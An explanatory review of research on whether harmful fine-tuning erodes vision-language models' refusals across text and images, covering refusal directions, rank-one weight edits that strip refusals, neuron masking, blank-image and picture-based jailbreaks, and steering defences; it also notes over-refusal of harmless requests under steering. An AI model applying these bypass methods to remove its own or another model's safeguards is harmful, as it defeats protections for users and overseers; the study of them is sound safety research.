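# Does harmful fine-tuning cross between text and images in multimodal models?

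## How a multimodal model is built and where its refusals come from

A vision-language model takes text and images, such as photographs, charts or screenshots, as input and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help counterfeiting money. People who download an open model, or pay for access to a closed one, can train it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning often weakens the refusals. Researchers want to know whether fine-tuning on images weakens the refusal of text-only requests, and whether fine-tuning on text weakens the refusal of requests that include an image. The answer depends largely on which parts of the model process both kinds of request.

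### The path of a request

Most open vision-language models follow the design of LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. LLaVA joins an existing image network to an existing language model. The image network, or encoder, cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes it. A projector then converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model, called the language backbone in this role, reads the converted vectors together with the user's question and writes the answer.

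LLaVA's projector was a single matrix **W**. If X is the image and g the encoder, the backbone receives H = W · g(X). Later projectors are a little larger. The one in LLaVA-1.5 is a two-layer network that turns 1,024 numbers per patch into 4,096, the width of the backbone (*OnceSelect*, 2026). *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) and the model in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) keep the same layout with newer backbones. In Qwen3-VL, the projector is called a merger and compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one vector.

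Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a banknote and asks which country issued it. The encoder produces the patch vectors and the projector converts them. The software splits the typed question into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the backbone looks up a vector for each token in a table of its own, the embedding table. Both sets of vectors then go into one sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises this procedure for the model Qwen2.5-VL, notes that the patch vectors enter the context in the same way as the embedding of any other token. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the whole computation in one line:

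p(a | x, q) = f( a | [ P(E(x)) ; emb(q) ] )

Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer; E is the encoder, P the projector, f the backbone and emb its embedding table. The square brackets join the two sequences end to end. A text-only request has no first sequence, which leaves p(a | q) = f( a | emb(q) ), so it does not use the encoder or the projector.

Some models take in images differently. Qwen3-VL uses image tokens but also adds visual features directly to the activations of the backbone's first three layers. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) contrasts LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, which feed the image in as extra tokens, with Llama 3.2, which feeds it in through separate cross-attention layers. In these layers, the text activations draw information from the image, so a request without an image gives them nothing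 to draw on. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the cross-attention layers sit after every fourth ordinary layer and add about 100 billion parameters to the largest model.

A "text-only" request must have no image attached, not even a blank one. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white canvas to requests and changed nothing else. On harmless prompts that sound risky, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rose from 12% to 63%. The rate for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B changed by about 30 points, while the rates for three other open models did not change. On a set of harmful prompts, the same canvas made models somewhat safer. Experimenters who add a placeholder image to text requests because their test software expects one may therefore be measuring the placeholder's effect.

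### Where the refusals come from

The backbone has usually been trained as a chatbot before it is connected to an encoder. Its developers have already taught it to refuse harmful requests, using only text. They typically train it on example answers and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which human judgements of its answers steer the training. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) describes this order as the usual one and tests two common backbones in their original state. On AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered none and Vicuna-7B about 3%. But Vicuna's refusals were easy to bypass. When the researchers appended a demand that the reply begin with a phrase of agreement, it answered 69%, compared with 7.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

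When developers attach an image encoder to such a backbone, the finished model starts with refusals it learned only from text. Building the model this way doesn't guarantee that an image will trigger those refusals.

Not every multimodal model started as a safety-trained text model. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super started from a base model trained only on text, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how its developers added large amounts of image data during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, so there was no finished chatbot that already refused requests. Developers released other recent models, such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, as natively multimodal. Findings about text models that gained vision after safety training may not apply to these models.

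### Harmful and benign fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights θ by Δθ to make a new set of answers more probable. It minimises the sum of −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ ; θ + Δθ) over the training examples, where uᵢ is the user's input and aᵢ is the answer to imitate. This objective does not protect refusals unless the examples contain some.

Harmful fine-tuning uses examples that contain harmful answers, whether they were included deliberately or by accident. Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary task data without harmful answers. Both can change all of the model's weights or train only a small addition to them, commonly with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + (α/r)·BA. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the strength of the addition. A 4,096-by-4,096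 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA pair for it holds 131,072 at rank 16 and about a million at rank 128. This saves memory and computing time, but a LoRA addition to the backbone is still used in computing every answer, including answers to requests without an image.

Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can undo refusals in text models. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful question-and-answer pairs for under $0.20. They then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5. The share with the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten pairs and to 80% with a hundred. Benign data also raised the rate, but by less. After one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of everyday instructions,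 it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on LLaVA's image data gave a similar rate. Qi and colleagues offered two explanations for the benign case without deciding between them. The model may forget its earlier safety training, or training it to be helpful may conflict with its tendency to refuse.

The line between harmful and benign data is not always clear. In another of their experiments, ten conversations taught the model to adopt the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". None contained toxic material, and OpenAI's moderation filter flagged none of them, yet the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 87.3%.

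Most later studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, but they score it differently. Zong and colleagues count a reply as a success if it contains none of the stock refusal phrases on a list. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, use a second model, Llama-Guard-3, to classify whether the reply is harmful. A rambling reply that neither refuses nor helps counts as a success under the phrase list but probably not under the classifier. Differences in the rate within one study are therefore more informative than differences between studies.

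### Four combinations of training and test

Training data can be text or images, and so can the test requests. That gives four cells.

| | Test on text-only requests | Test on requests with an image |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on text** | Same modality | Cross-modal |
| **Training on images** | Cross-modal | Same modality |

Qi and colleagues' experiments on text data belong in the top left cell. Cross-modal transfer is a change in safety in one modality caused by training in the other, so only experiments in the two cells marked cross-modal can detect it. Many researchers have trained on images and tested on text, partly because every developer who adds vision to a chatbot trains it on images, whether or not anyone then checks its refusals. Few researchers have trained a model on harmful text alone and directly tested it on image requests.

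Training these models on images also trains them to write text, because text is all they output. Each training example pairs an image and a question with a written answer, and in LLaVA's training, as in most, the loss is computed only on the answer. Many image datasets also include text-only examples. About a third of the 1.2 million examples in Qwen3-VL's supervised fine-tuning have no image or video. If a model's text refusals weaken after training on such a mixture, the text-only examples may have contributed.

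The test side also hides a distinction. Take a request for help with counterfeiting, which a user can put in any of these forms:

- **In words.** The user types "How do I print fake banknotes?" and attaches nothing.
- **As an innocent question about a telling picture.** The user uploads a photograph of sheets of banknotes coming off a basement press and types "List the steps for doing this."
- **As words printed in an image.** The user uploads a picture of the sentence "How to print fake banknotes" and types "Give the steps for the activity in the image."

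The photograph of the press is a case of image-grounded harm, because the typed words are innocent and a model can recognise the danger only by looking. The printed sentence also arrives through the encoder, but once the model has read it, the content is the same as in the typed version. Both requests belong in the right-hand column of the grid, and a model may treat them very differently. (If the typed question itself gives the harm away, the test suffers from text leakage and says little about images.)

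In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on ten models with 472 harmful intents. For the two image versions, they used one fixed, neutral question to ask for the steps of the activity shown.

| Share of requests refused | In words, no image | Neutral question, harmful picture | Neutral question, words printed in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
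| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100% |

Printed words drew more refusals than pictures in all ten models. Part of the gap may arise because a picture conveys an intent less exactly than a sentence does, so a model may not have understood what it was supposed to refuse. Li and colleagues also picked intents that models reliably refuse in text, which raises the rates in the first column. The starting rates still matter for any fine-tuning experiment. GLM-4.1V refuses only about a tenth of the harmful pictures, so even training that removed every refusal would lower its rate by only about ten points. A small drop would therefore be poor evidence that its image safety had held.

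### Why the two directions are not symmetrical

Fine-tuning can update only part of a model, and developers differ in which parts they train. Liu and colleagues first trained only LLaVA's projector, on 595,000 captioned images, then trained the projector and backbone together, keeping the encoder frozen throughout. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage that trains the encoder and projector while the backbone stays frozen. *Read Before You Use* (2026) applies LoRA to the backbone of Qwen3-VL and freezes the visual components. The effect on text-only requests follows from the formulas above.

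| Image training run | Encoder | Projector | Backbone | Can text-only answers change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, stage 1 | frozen | trained | frozen | No |
| Lee, O'Neill and colleagues | frozen | trained | frozen | No |
| *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report*, stage 2 | trained | trained | frozen | No |
| Liu and colleagues, stage 2 | frozen | trained | trained | Yes |
| *OnceSelect* | frozen | trained | LoRA, rank 128 | Yes |
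| *Read Before You Use* | frozen | frozen | LoRA, rank 16 | Yes |
| *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, after the first stage | trained | trained | trained | Yes |

Training on images can weaken a model's refusals of text-only requests only if it changes the backbone. If the backbone is frozen, the model answers text-only requests with the same weights as before, however harmful the training images were, so any measured difference comes from random sampling or a mistake. The same is true of a Llama-style model if training changes only the image encoder and the cross-attention layers.

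In a LLaVA-type model, training on text changes only the backbone. Text examples do not pass through the encoder or the projector, so they produce no gradient for either, even if the developer has left both trainable. The backbone also processes every image request, so any change from text training is in a component that all later requests pass through, with or without an image.

The protected case, in which the language model stays frozen, is less common in practice because freezing it lowers performance. Zong and colleagues call fine-tuning the language model essential for good results. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues gave a frozen model of 743 billion parameters usable vision with a projector of 50 million, but they note that most current models train the encoder and language model together. The best choice of which parts to train also depends on the task. *When MLLMs miss what humans read*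 (2026) tested models on reading text that people make out by squinting. Training the language model alone gave a score of 27, and training the encoder with it gave 72.

Images pass through the backbone, but a change to the backbone doesn't necessarily affect how the model handles them. There is good evidence that skills can transfer from text to images. The Qwen Team trained the backbone of Qwen3-VL on text-only answers from a stronger model and reports clear gains in reasoning about images too. It is harder to predict whether the loss of a refusal transfers as easily, because the backbone receives visual vectors in the same format as words but with different content. In the model that Lee, O'Neill and colleagues examined, the average image vector and the average text vector were almost unrelated on entering the backbone, with a cosine similarity of 0.02, but their similarity was 0.91 by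 the 77th layer. A change that text training makes in the early layers could therefore affect text and leave images nearly unchanged, while a change in the late layers would be more likely to affect both.

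## The view that one refusal mechanism serves every modality

The main argument for a shared refusal mechanism is that one backbone handles every request, and in most models it learned to refuse from text alone. On this view, the backbone learned to respond to the harmful meaning of a request, whether the request is expressed in text or an image. Most developers do little safety training on images, so it is unclear what would produce a second mechanism.

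D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, argue that current models already have substantial safety abilities for images that go largely unused. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, go further and argue that a compact set of neurons governs safety in text, images and audio alike. The idea is also attractive in practice, because harmful images for safety training are much harder to collect than harmful sentences, and a defence built from text alone wouldn't need them.

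People who hold this view accept that models refuse harmful pictures less reliably than harmful sentences. They think the refusal mechanism is intact but that pictures activate it less than text does. If so, activating the mechanism artificially should make a model refuse harmful image requests, and disabling it should remove refusals in both modalities. Most of the evidence comes from these two kinds of intervention.

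### Computing, adding and removing a refusal direction

While the backbone reads a request, it keeps a vector of activations for each token, and every layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in this space controls refusal in text models. They computed it as follows:

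1. Run the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Record the activations x at every layer, at the template tokens that follow the instruction, where the model has read the whole request but has not begun to answer.
2. Average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. This gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position.
3. Try out the candidates on 32 further instructions of each kind. Keep the vector that best controls refusals and changes other behaviour least.

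If H is the harmful set and S the harmless set, the refusal direction r and the two interventions are:

r = (1/|H|) Σ x(t) over t in H − (1/|S|) Σ x(t) over t in S

Adding: x′ = x + r

Removing: x′ = x − r̂ (r̂ᵀx), where r̂ = r / ‖r‖

The number r̂ᵀx measures how far the activation x extends along the direction. Suppose activations had only two components, with x = (3, 4) and r = (2, 0). Adding r gives (5, 4), and removing the direction gives (0, 4). The second component, which stands for everything else the model represents about the request, stays the same in both cases. Arditi and colleagues added the vector at one layer but removed the direction at every layer, because later layers could otherwise add it back.

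The experiments covered 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the refusal direction stopped most refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The same removal works as a permanent edit to the weights, W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW, applied to each matrix that writes to the residual stream. After this edit, Qwen 7B answered 79.2% of 159 harmful requests, up from 7.0%. The change to each matrix has rank one, so even the smallest LoRA could express it. Fine-tuning could therefore remove refusals through a very small change to the backbone.

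Later studies have complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differ, although steering with any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, summarises findings that whole families of directions can control refusal and that models encode the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites evidence that steering vectors generalise unreliably.

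The shared view is consistent with there being several refusal directions, provided that text and image requests use the same ones. The separation of harmfulness from refusal is harder to reconcile with this view, because a model could produce refusals through one common step and still recognise harm differently in text and in images.

### Steering image requests with directions from text

D'Incà and colleagues computed refusal directions from text alone, using harmful instructions that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then asked Qwen3-VL 8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5 8B to caption safe and unsafe images while they changed the activations h at one layer:

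h′ = h + α (d̂ᵀh) d̂

Here d̂ is the text-derived direction, scaled to length one, and α is the strength. The formula amplifies the component an activation already has along that direction. This is a more informative test than adding the vector, which can make a model refuse anything. At the large majority of layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones.

They also refused many safe images, and the rate reached 96.4% at layer 10 of Gemma 3. This happened because image inputs lay far towards the refusal side whether or not their content was dangerous. This offset is one effect of the modality gap, the distance inside the backbone between the activations of text and of inputs with images. To correct the offset, D'Incà and colleagues ran the models on randomly coloured images with no content, averaged the activations and subtracted that average from the activations of real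 images. Unsafe images then lay closer to the refused texts, and safe images closer to the answered ones.

The full method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS), needs no harmful images and adds two safeguards to this re-centring. It steers only inputs that still lean towards refusal after the correction, and it limits the steering strength based on the distance to the nearest text average.

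| Share of images refused | Unsafe images, unmodified model | Unsafe images, MARS | Safe images, MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% |

Without re-centring, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images and 97.1% of the unsafe ones, so the direction no longer distinguished them. The method also raised refusal rates on unsafe videos paired with innocent questions, from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL3.5.

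A direction computed from text alone separates dangerous pictures from safe ones, which would be hard to explain if the backbone represented harm in text and harm in images independently. But the direction only worked well after a correction measured on images, and in one model, Qwen3.5, steering lowered the score on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, from 50.8 to 38.2. The task was also captioning, and describing an unsafe picture is not the same as helping someone cause harm, so the low refusal rates of the unmodified models are not necessarily failures.

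To show that a model relies on a direction for its ordinary refusals, researchers have to suppress that direction and see whether the refusals disappear; using it to induce refusals isn't enough. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and Phi-3-Vision. With a refusal direction suppressed, the models answered questions about images that they had previously refused, and their answers generally matched the images. Refusals of image requests therefore depend on directions of this kind in the backbone. This result alone doesn't show that text refusals depend on the same directions.

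Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried a more direct way of making models respond to risky image-text requests as they do to harmful text. In their pilot test, a model responded safely to 98.3% of requests when the harm was in the text and to 53.3% when it was in the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, they then took the model's average activation on harmful-text requests it had refused and subtracted its average activation on risky image-text requests it had answered. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations on risky image-text requests made a refusal much more likely.

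It also raised refusals of benign requests at most layers. The effect was much larger on risky requests than on benign ones at a few layers just before those that most directly produce refusals, such as layer 16 of Qwen3-VL and layer 15 of Gemma, so Xiao and colleagues chose their vector from these layers. On SIUO, a benchmark in which a harmless text and a harmless image become dangerous in combination, the unrefined vector cut unsafe answers from 46.7% to 25.1% for Qwen3-VL and from 68.9% to 11.4% for Gemma. Gemma's score on a test of general ability fell from 62.8 to 56.0, but further optimisation of the vector recovered most of that loss.

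This vector contains the signal of harmful text along with anything else that distinguishes the text requests from the image requests, because half of the subtraction comes from image requests. Adding it moves an image request towards the region where refused text requests lie, and the later layers then produce a refusal. This is good evidence that the two modalities share a final stage, but weaker evidence about whether the model recognises harm in the same way in both.

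Xiao and colleagues' analysis of failures suggests that models often recognize a risk but don't refuse. In 37% of the 200 unsafe answers they read from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model seemed to overlook the risk in the input. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky element without treating it as a reason for caution. In one case, it correctly identified a pistol and then gave tips for swapping its parts. A defender of the view that one mechanism serves every modality can say that the signal was too weak to trigger it, and the success of steering fits that explanation.

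### How much the directions overlap

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) compared two vectors at three layers in each of five models: LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B. The first was a refusal direction computed from text-only prompts, and the second was the average shift in activations from attaching a harmless image to a prompt. Their cosine similarity was positive in all 15 model-layer combinations, with a mean of 0.35 and a range of 0.17 to 0.65.

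A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. At 0.35, the angle is about 70 degrees, and only about 12% of the squared length of one vector lies along the other (0.35² ≈ 0.12). This is still far more overlap than between two random vectors with 4,096 components, whose cosine would typically be about 0.013 in absolute value. But that baseline is too low for real models, because their activations concentrate in relatively few directions, so even unrelated vectors from the same layer can overlap more than random ones. Yin and colleagues also calculate a probability of about 1 in 33,000 of getting 15 positive results by chance, but this treats three layers of the same model as independent. If each model is counted once, the probability is 1 in 32.

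The comparison is also limited because the second vector describes how attaching an image changes the activations and is not a refusal direction for images. Yin and colleagues interpret both vectors as running from refusal towards compliance. On that reading, an image moves the backbone's activations partway along the axis that text refusals use, which weakens a refusal the model would otherwise have given. A cosine of 0.35 supports the claim that images disturb some of the same structure, but it can't show that image and text requests share one mechanism. Most of the image's effect lies outside the text-derived direction.

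Intervention gives better evidence that the shared part matters. When Yin and colleagues subtracted the text-derived direction from requests with jailbreak images, refusals rose by 17 points on average. Subtracting a random direction of the same size lowered refusals by 1 point, and subtracting the image shift itself raised them by 22. The effect of the text-derived direction varied greatly between test settings. Subtracting it at the middle layer had no effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B but raised refusals by 58 points in Pixtral. These figures are based on counts of stock refusal phrases. In a related test of the image shift, the average gain shrank from 41 points to 8 when a second model judged the replies, because it classed most of the replies from before the intervention as refusals already.

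This audit and MARS partly conflict. D'Incà and colleagues found that images lie on the refusal side of the text-derived direction, while Yin and colleagues interpret images as pushing activations towards compliance. Both results may be correct, because the two groups used different models and D'Incà and colleagues measured where image activations lie, whereas Yin and colleagues measured how an image moves the activations of a given prompt. Still, the results make it unlikely that images act on the refusal direction in one simple way across all models.

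### Switching off neurons

If every modality shares one refusal mechanism, damaging it at one point should also weaken refusals in all of them. Li and colleagues, cited above, searched for individual neurons that cause models to refuse harmful text. They found 48 to 130 in each model, under 0.01% of its neurons. They then held each of these neurons at its average value for safe requests, as if the model had read something harmless.

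Disabling the neurons reduced refusals of directly harmful questions by 43 points on average across the ten models. Refusals fell by 20 points when a neutral question came with a harmful picture, although the researchers had used no pictures to find the neurons. In Qwen3.5-9B, refusals fell by 33 points for harmful pictures and 8 points for harmful questions. The same search with harmful pictures found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new pictures.

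So the text neurons matter for refusing harmful pictures, and no comparable set of picture neurons was found. But disabling the text neurons lowered the average refusal rate for harmful pictures from 65% to about 46%, so something else supports the remaining refusals. Further tests by Li and colleagues suggest that it is spread over at least 50 directions in the activations, compared with about five for text.

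Yu and colleagues report a larger shared component. For text, images and audio separately, they looked for neurons that respond strongly to harmful requests but not to ordinary ones, then kept those that appeared in all three sets. Masking these shared neurons raised the attack success rate across all combinations of modalities from 29.1% to 45.2% in a Qwen model and from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA. Masking the same number of random neurons raised it by about one percentage point.

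In tests with images, masking every safety neuron found with images raised the attack success rate by 29.4 points in Qwen, and masking only the shared subset raised it by 22.4 points. For VITA, the increases were 17.7 and 16.8 points. By this rough measure, most of the image safety that these neurons provide comes from the shared ones.

The two studies select different kinds of neuron. Li and colleagues required evidence that each neuron causes refusals, while Yu and colleagues chose neurons by how strongly they respond and tested them only as a group. A neuron that helps the model process dangerous subjects could meet Yu and colleagues' criterion but not Li and colleagues'. Both studies still provide evidence that a component contributes to refusals in more than one modality.

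### The parallel with languages

Text models face a similar problem, since they received most of their safety training in English and have to apply it in other languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 other languages. Removing a refusal direction computed only from English prompts sharply increased harmful answers in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked, and models then answered around 90% or more of harmful requests in most languages.

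Safety varied widely across the languages to begin with. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages are nearly parallel, but that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. The shared view gives the same explanation for images, that one mechanism receives a weaker input. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) connects the two cases, reporting that languages with more safety neurons had lower attack success rates whether the risk lay mainly in the text or mainly in the image.

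Researchers also report that harmful fine-tuning in one language weakens refusals in others, which is a closer parallel to the question about images. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) includes multilingual fine-tuning among nine attacks on 21 open models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, with little loss of ability. But the paper gives only one harmfulness score per attack, so readers can't tell how much of the damage passed from one language to another, and the results add little evidence about transfer between languages.

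The comparison between languages and modalities is limited because languages may share more with each other than text and images do. All languages enter the model through the same embedding table, and the model usually learned them together during its original training. Images enter through an encoder that developers often attached later.

### What the view predicts for fine-tuning

If one mechanism produces refusals for every kind of request, fine-tuning that damages it should have similar effects in all four cells of the grid.

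| | Test on text-only requests | Test on requests with an image |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on harmful text** | Refusals fall | Refusals fall by a similar proportion |
| **Training on harmful images, backbone trainable** | Refusals fall by a similar proportion | Refusals fall |

The prediction is about proportional drops in refusals because models often refuse fewer image requests even before fine-tuning. Benign fine-tuning should produce the same pattern with smaller drops. Safety improvements should also transfer between text and images, so textual unlearning, which trains a model on text to stop giving harmful answers, should make it safer with images.

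The prediction that harmful fine-tuning crosses between text and images is firmest if training damages the shared stage that turns recognised harm into a refusal. Fine-tuning on images might instead teach the model to ignore dangerous details in pictures, in which case its text refusals could survive even though both modalities share that stage. The clearest evidence against the view would be a model that refuses harmful text and harmful pictures equally well before fine-tuning, then loses most of its refusals in the modality used for training and keeps nearly all of them in the other.

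## The view that safety stays with the modality in which it was taught

On the rival view, the backbone learned to refuse only in response to the activations that text produces, because it learned its refusals from text. Images produce different activations, so a sentence may trigger a refusal while a photograph that means the same thing to a person does not. People who hold this view expect a model to be safe with images only where its developers used images in its safety training.

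### The same harm as a picture and as a caption

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, compared how models respond to toxic content in images and in text. They collected 20,531 images from public datasets, of which 10,631 showed alcohol, cigarettes, guns, knives or insulting gestures and 9,900 were bloody or pornographic. A captioning model described each image, giving each a caption with roughly the same meaning. The researchers then gave a model either the picture or the caption, asked it to describe the toxic content, and had a second model judge whether the reply was toxic. They also ran the captions through each model's original backbone.

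| Safe responses, average of seven categories | Original backbone, caption | Vision-language model, caption | Vision-language model, picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 33.8% | 33.0% | 0.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 23.5% | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 75.9% | 74.6% | 4.6% |

Adding vision hardly changed how the models handled captions, so the refusals learned from text were still there, but they didn't extend to pictures. Qwen-VL-Chat responded safely to 86.9% of the captions about guns and 5.7% of the pictures of them. Not every low figure is a failure, since describing a photograph of a beer is hardly dangerous. But describing a caption about a beer is no more dangerous, and the models refused to do that far more often.

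Xu and colleagues then looked for the layers where a refusal begins. A language model's output layer turns the final activation into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Applied to the activation at an intermediate layer j, it gives a provisional distribution Pⱼ, and the change from the layer before is

Dⱼ(x) = log [ Pⱼ(x) / Pⱼ₋₁(x) ]

for each word x. The researchers told the models to apologise if the input was toxic and noted the first layer at which a word like "sorry" gained more than any other word. Attention to the toxic words in the caption peaked around the same layers. Blocking that attention five layers at a time reduced refusals most when the block covered those layers.

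In the same layers, the average activations for a picture and its caption were much less similar than the pair's rating from CLIP, a separate model trained to match images with text. Xu and colleagues concluded that these layers recognize toxic meaning when it is represented the way text represents it, and that pictures reach them in a different form. To test this, they averaged the caption's activations at a given layer and added the result to every image token. The models then refused more pictures, especially when the researchers did this in the layers where refusals begin.

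The comparison with CLIP is weak evidence by itself, because similarities from two different networks aren't on the same scale. The repair is also weak evidence, because adding the caption's activations supplies the caption's content as well as its format. The model might therefore start refusing even if it hadn't detected anything wrong with the picture.

A training experiment by Xu and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained a LLaVA-type model with an extra loss that pulled each image's activations towards those of its caption at every layer, and included no safety training on images. The model responded safely to 21.2% of the toxic pictures on average, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6 on the same backbone. Their method also puts a related text next to each image, which could trigger some of the refusals, but even without that text the model was safer than LLaVA-1.5. Bringing images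 closer to text therefore seems to make some of the text refusals work on images. This supports the claim that distance keeps those refusals from working on images, and it means that the separation isn't permanent.

### Measuring the modality gap and moving activations back

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, measured the modality gap and then tried to remove it. Their main test set, VLSafe, has 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless picture that the model doesn't need to answer the question. They asked each question five ways: with the original picture, with a blank picture, with random noise added to the original, with a written caption instead of a picture, and with no picture or caption.

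For each version, they recorded the top layer's activation at the last input token, just before the model begins to answer. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these activations varied most, and plotted the activations along them. Versions with any kind of picture fell in one region and text-only versions in another. The unsafe answers divided in the same way.

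| Unsafe answers on VLSafe | Question alone | Question and caption | Question and blank image | Question and original image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1.9% | 5.5% | 56.9% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% | 1.3% | 38.5% | 31.8% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 4.1% | 5.3% | 52.4% | 57.1% |

The harmful words are the same in every column. To correct for the effect of the image, Liu, Shang and colleagues assumed that it adds a displacement to an otherwise ideal activation h*:

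h(x, img) = h*(x, img) + α [ h(x, img′) − h(x) ]

Here x is the question, img the picture and img′ a meaningless picture, and α sets the size of the displacement. Solving for the ideal activation gives

h*(x, img) = h(x, img) + α [ h(x) − h(x, img′) ]

The researchers measured how far a meaningless picture moves the last token's activation at every layer, then moved it back by that amount. With α = 1 and a separate correction for each question, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe answers fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. Using a single direction for all questions reduced them to 5.4%. Correcting only layers 5 to 24 worked less well, and doubling α damaged the model's answers.

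The result for separate corrections is less surprising if the attached picture is the meaningless one, because the two image terms then cancel at α = 1 and leave h(x), the activation for the question alone. In that case, the correction just removes the image. The result for the single direction is more informative because that direction has to work across different questions.

The method also worked less well when other researchers tested it. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to harmful questions with generated pictures. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 80.6% to 49.2% on one benchmark, fell slightly on another (77.3% to 73.8%) and rose from 39.3% to 46.2% on a third. The model's score on ScienceQA, a test of science questions, dropped from 64.0 to 45.2, whereas Liu, Shang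 and colleagues had reported a loss of about two points. So the displacement contributes to the loss of refusals, but subtracting it doesn't reliably restore them, probably because it also carries information the model needs.

### What a blank image does

The problem appears even when the image is blank. In *VLM-Guard*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA how to rob a bank. It refused when given only the text, but began listing steps when they attached a blank image. Across 100 harmful instructions, adding the blank image raised the attack success rate from 15% to 34%. Harmful and harmless questions formed fairly distinct groups in the model's activations when presented as text alone, and adding the blank image made those groups less distinct.

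A blank image can't convey harm or disguise it. If refusals depended only on what a request means, attaching one would change nothing.

Most of these results come from LLaVA-1.5 and related models, but newer models behave differently. When Li and colleagues added a blank image to openly harmful questions, the refusal rate changed by less than four percentage points in seven of the ten models they tested. The rate fell most in GLM-4.1V, from 79.2% to 71.8%, and rose in Qwen3-VL-2B from 85.6% to 95.6%. Models reliably refuse these questions in text, however, and a blank image might have a larger effect where refusals are weaker.

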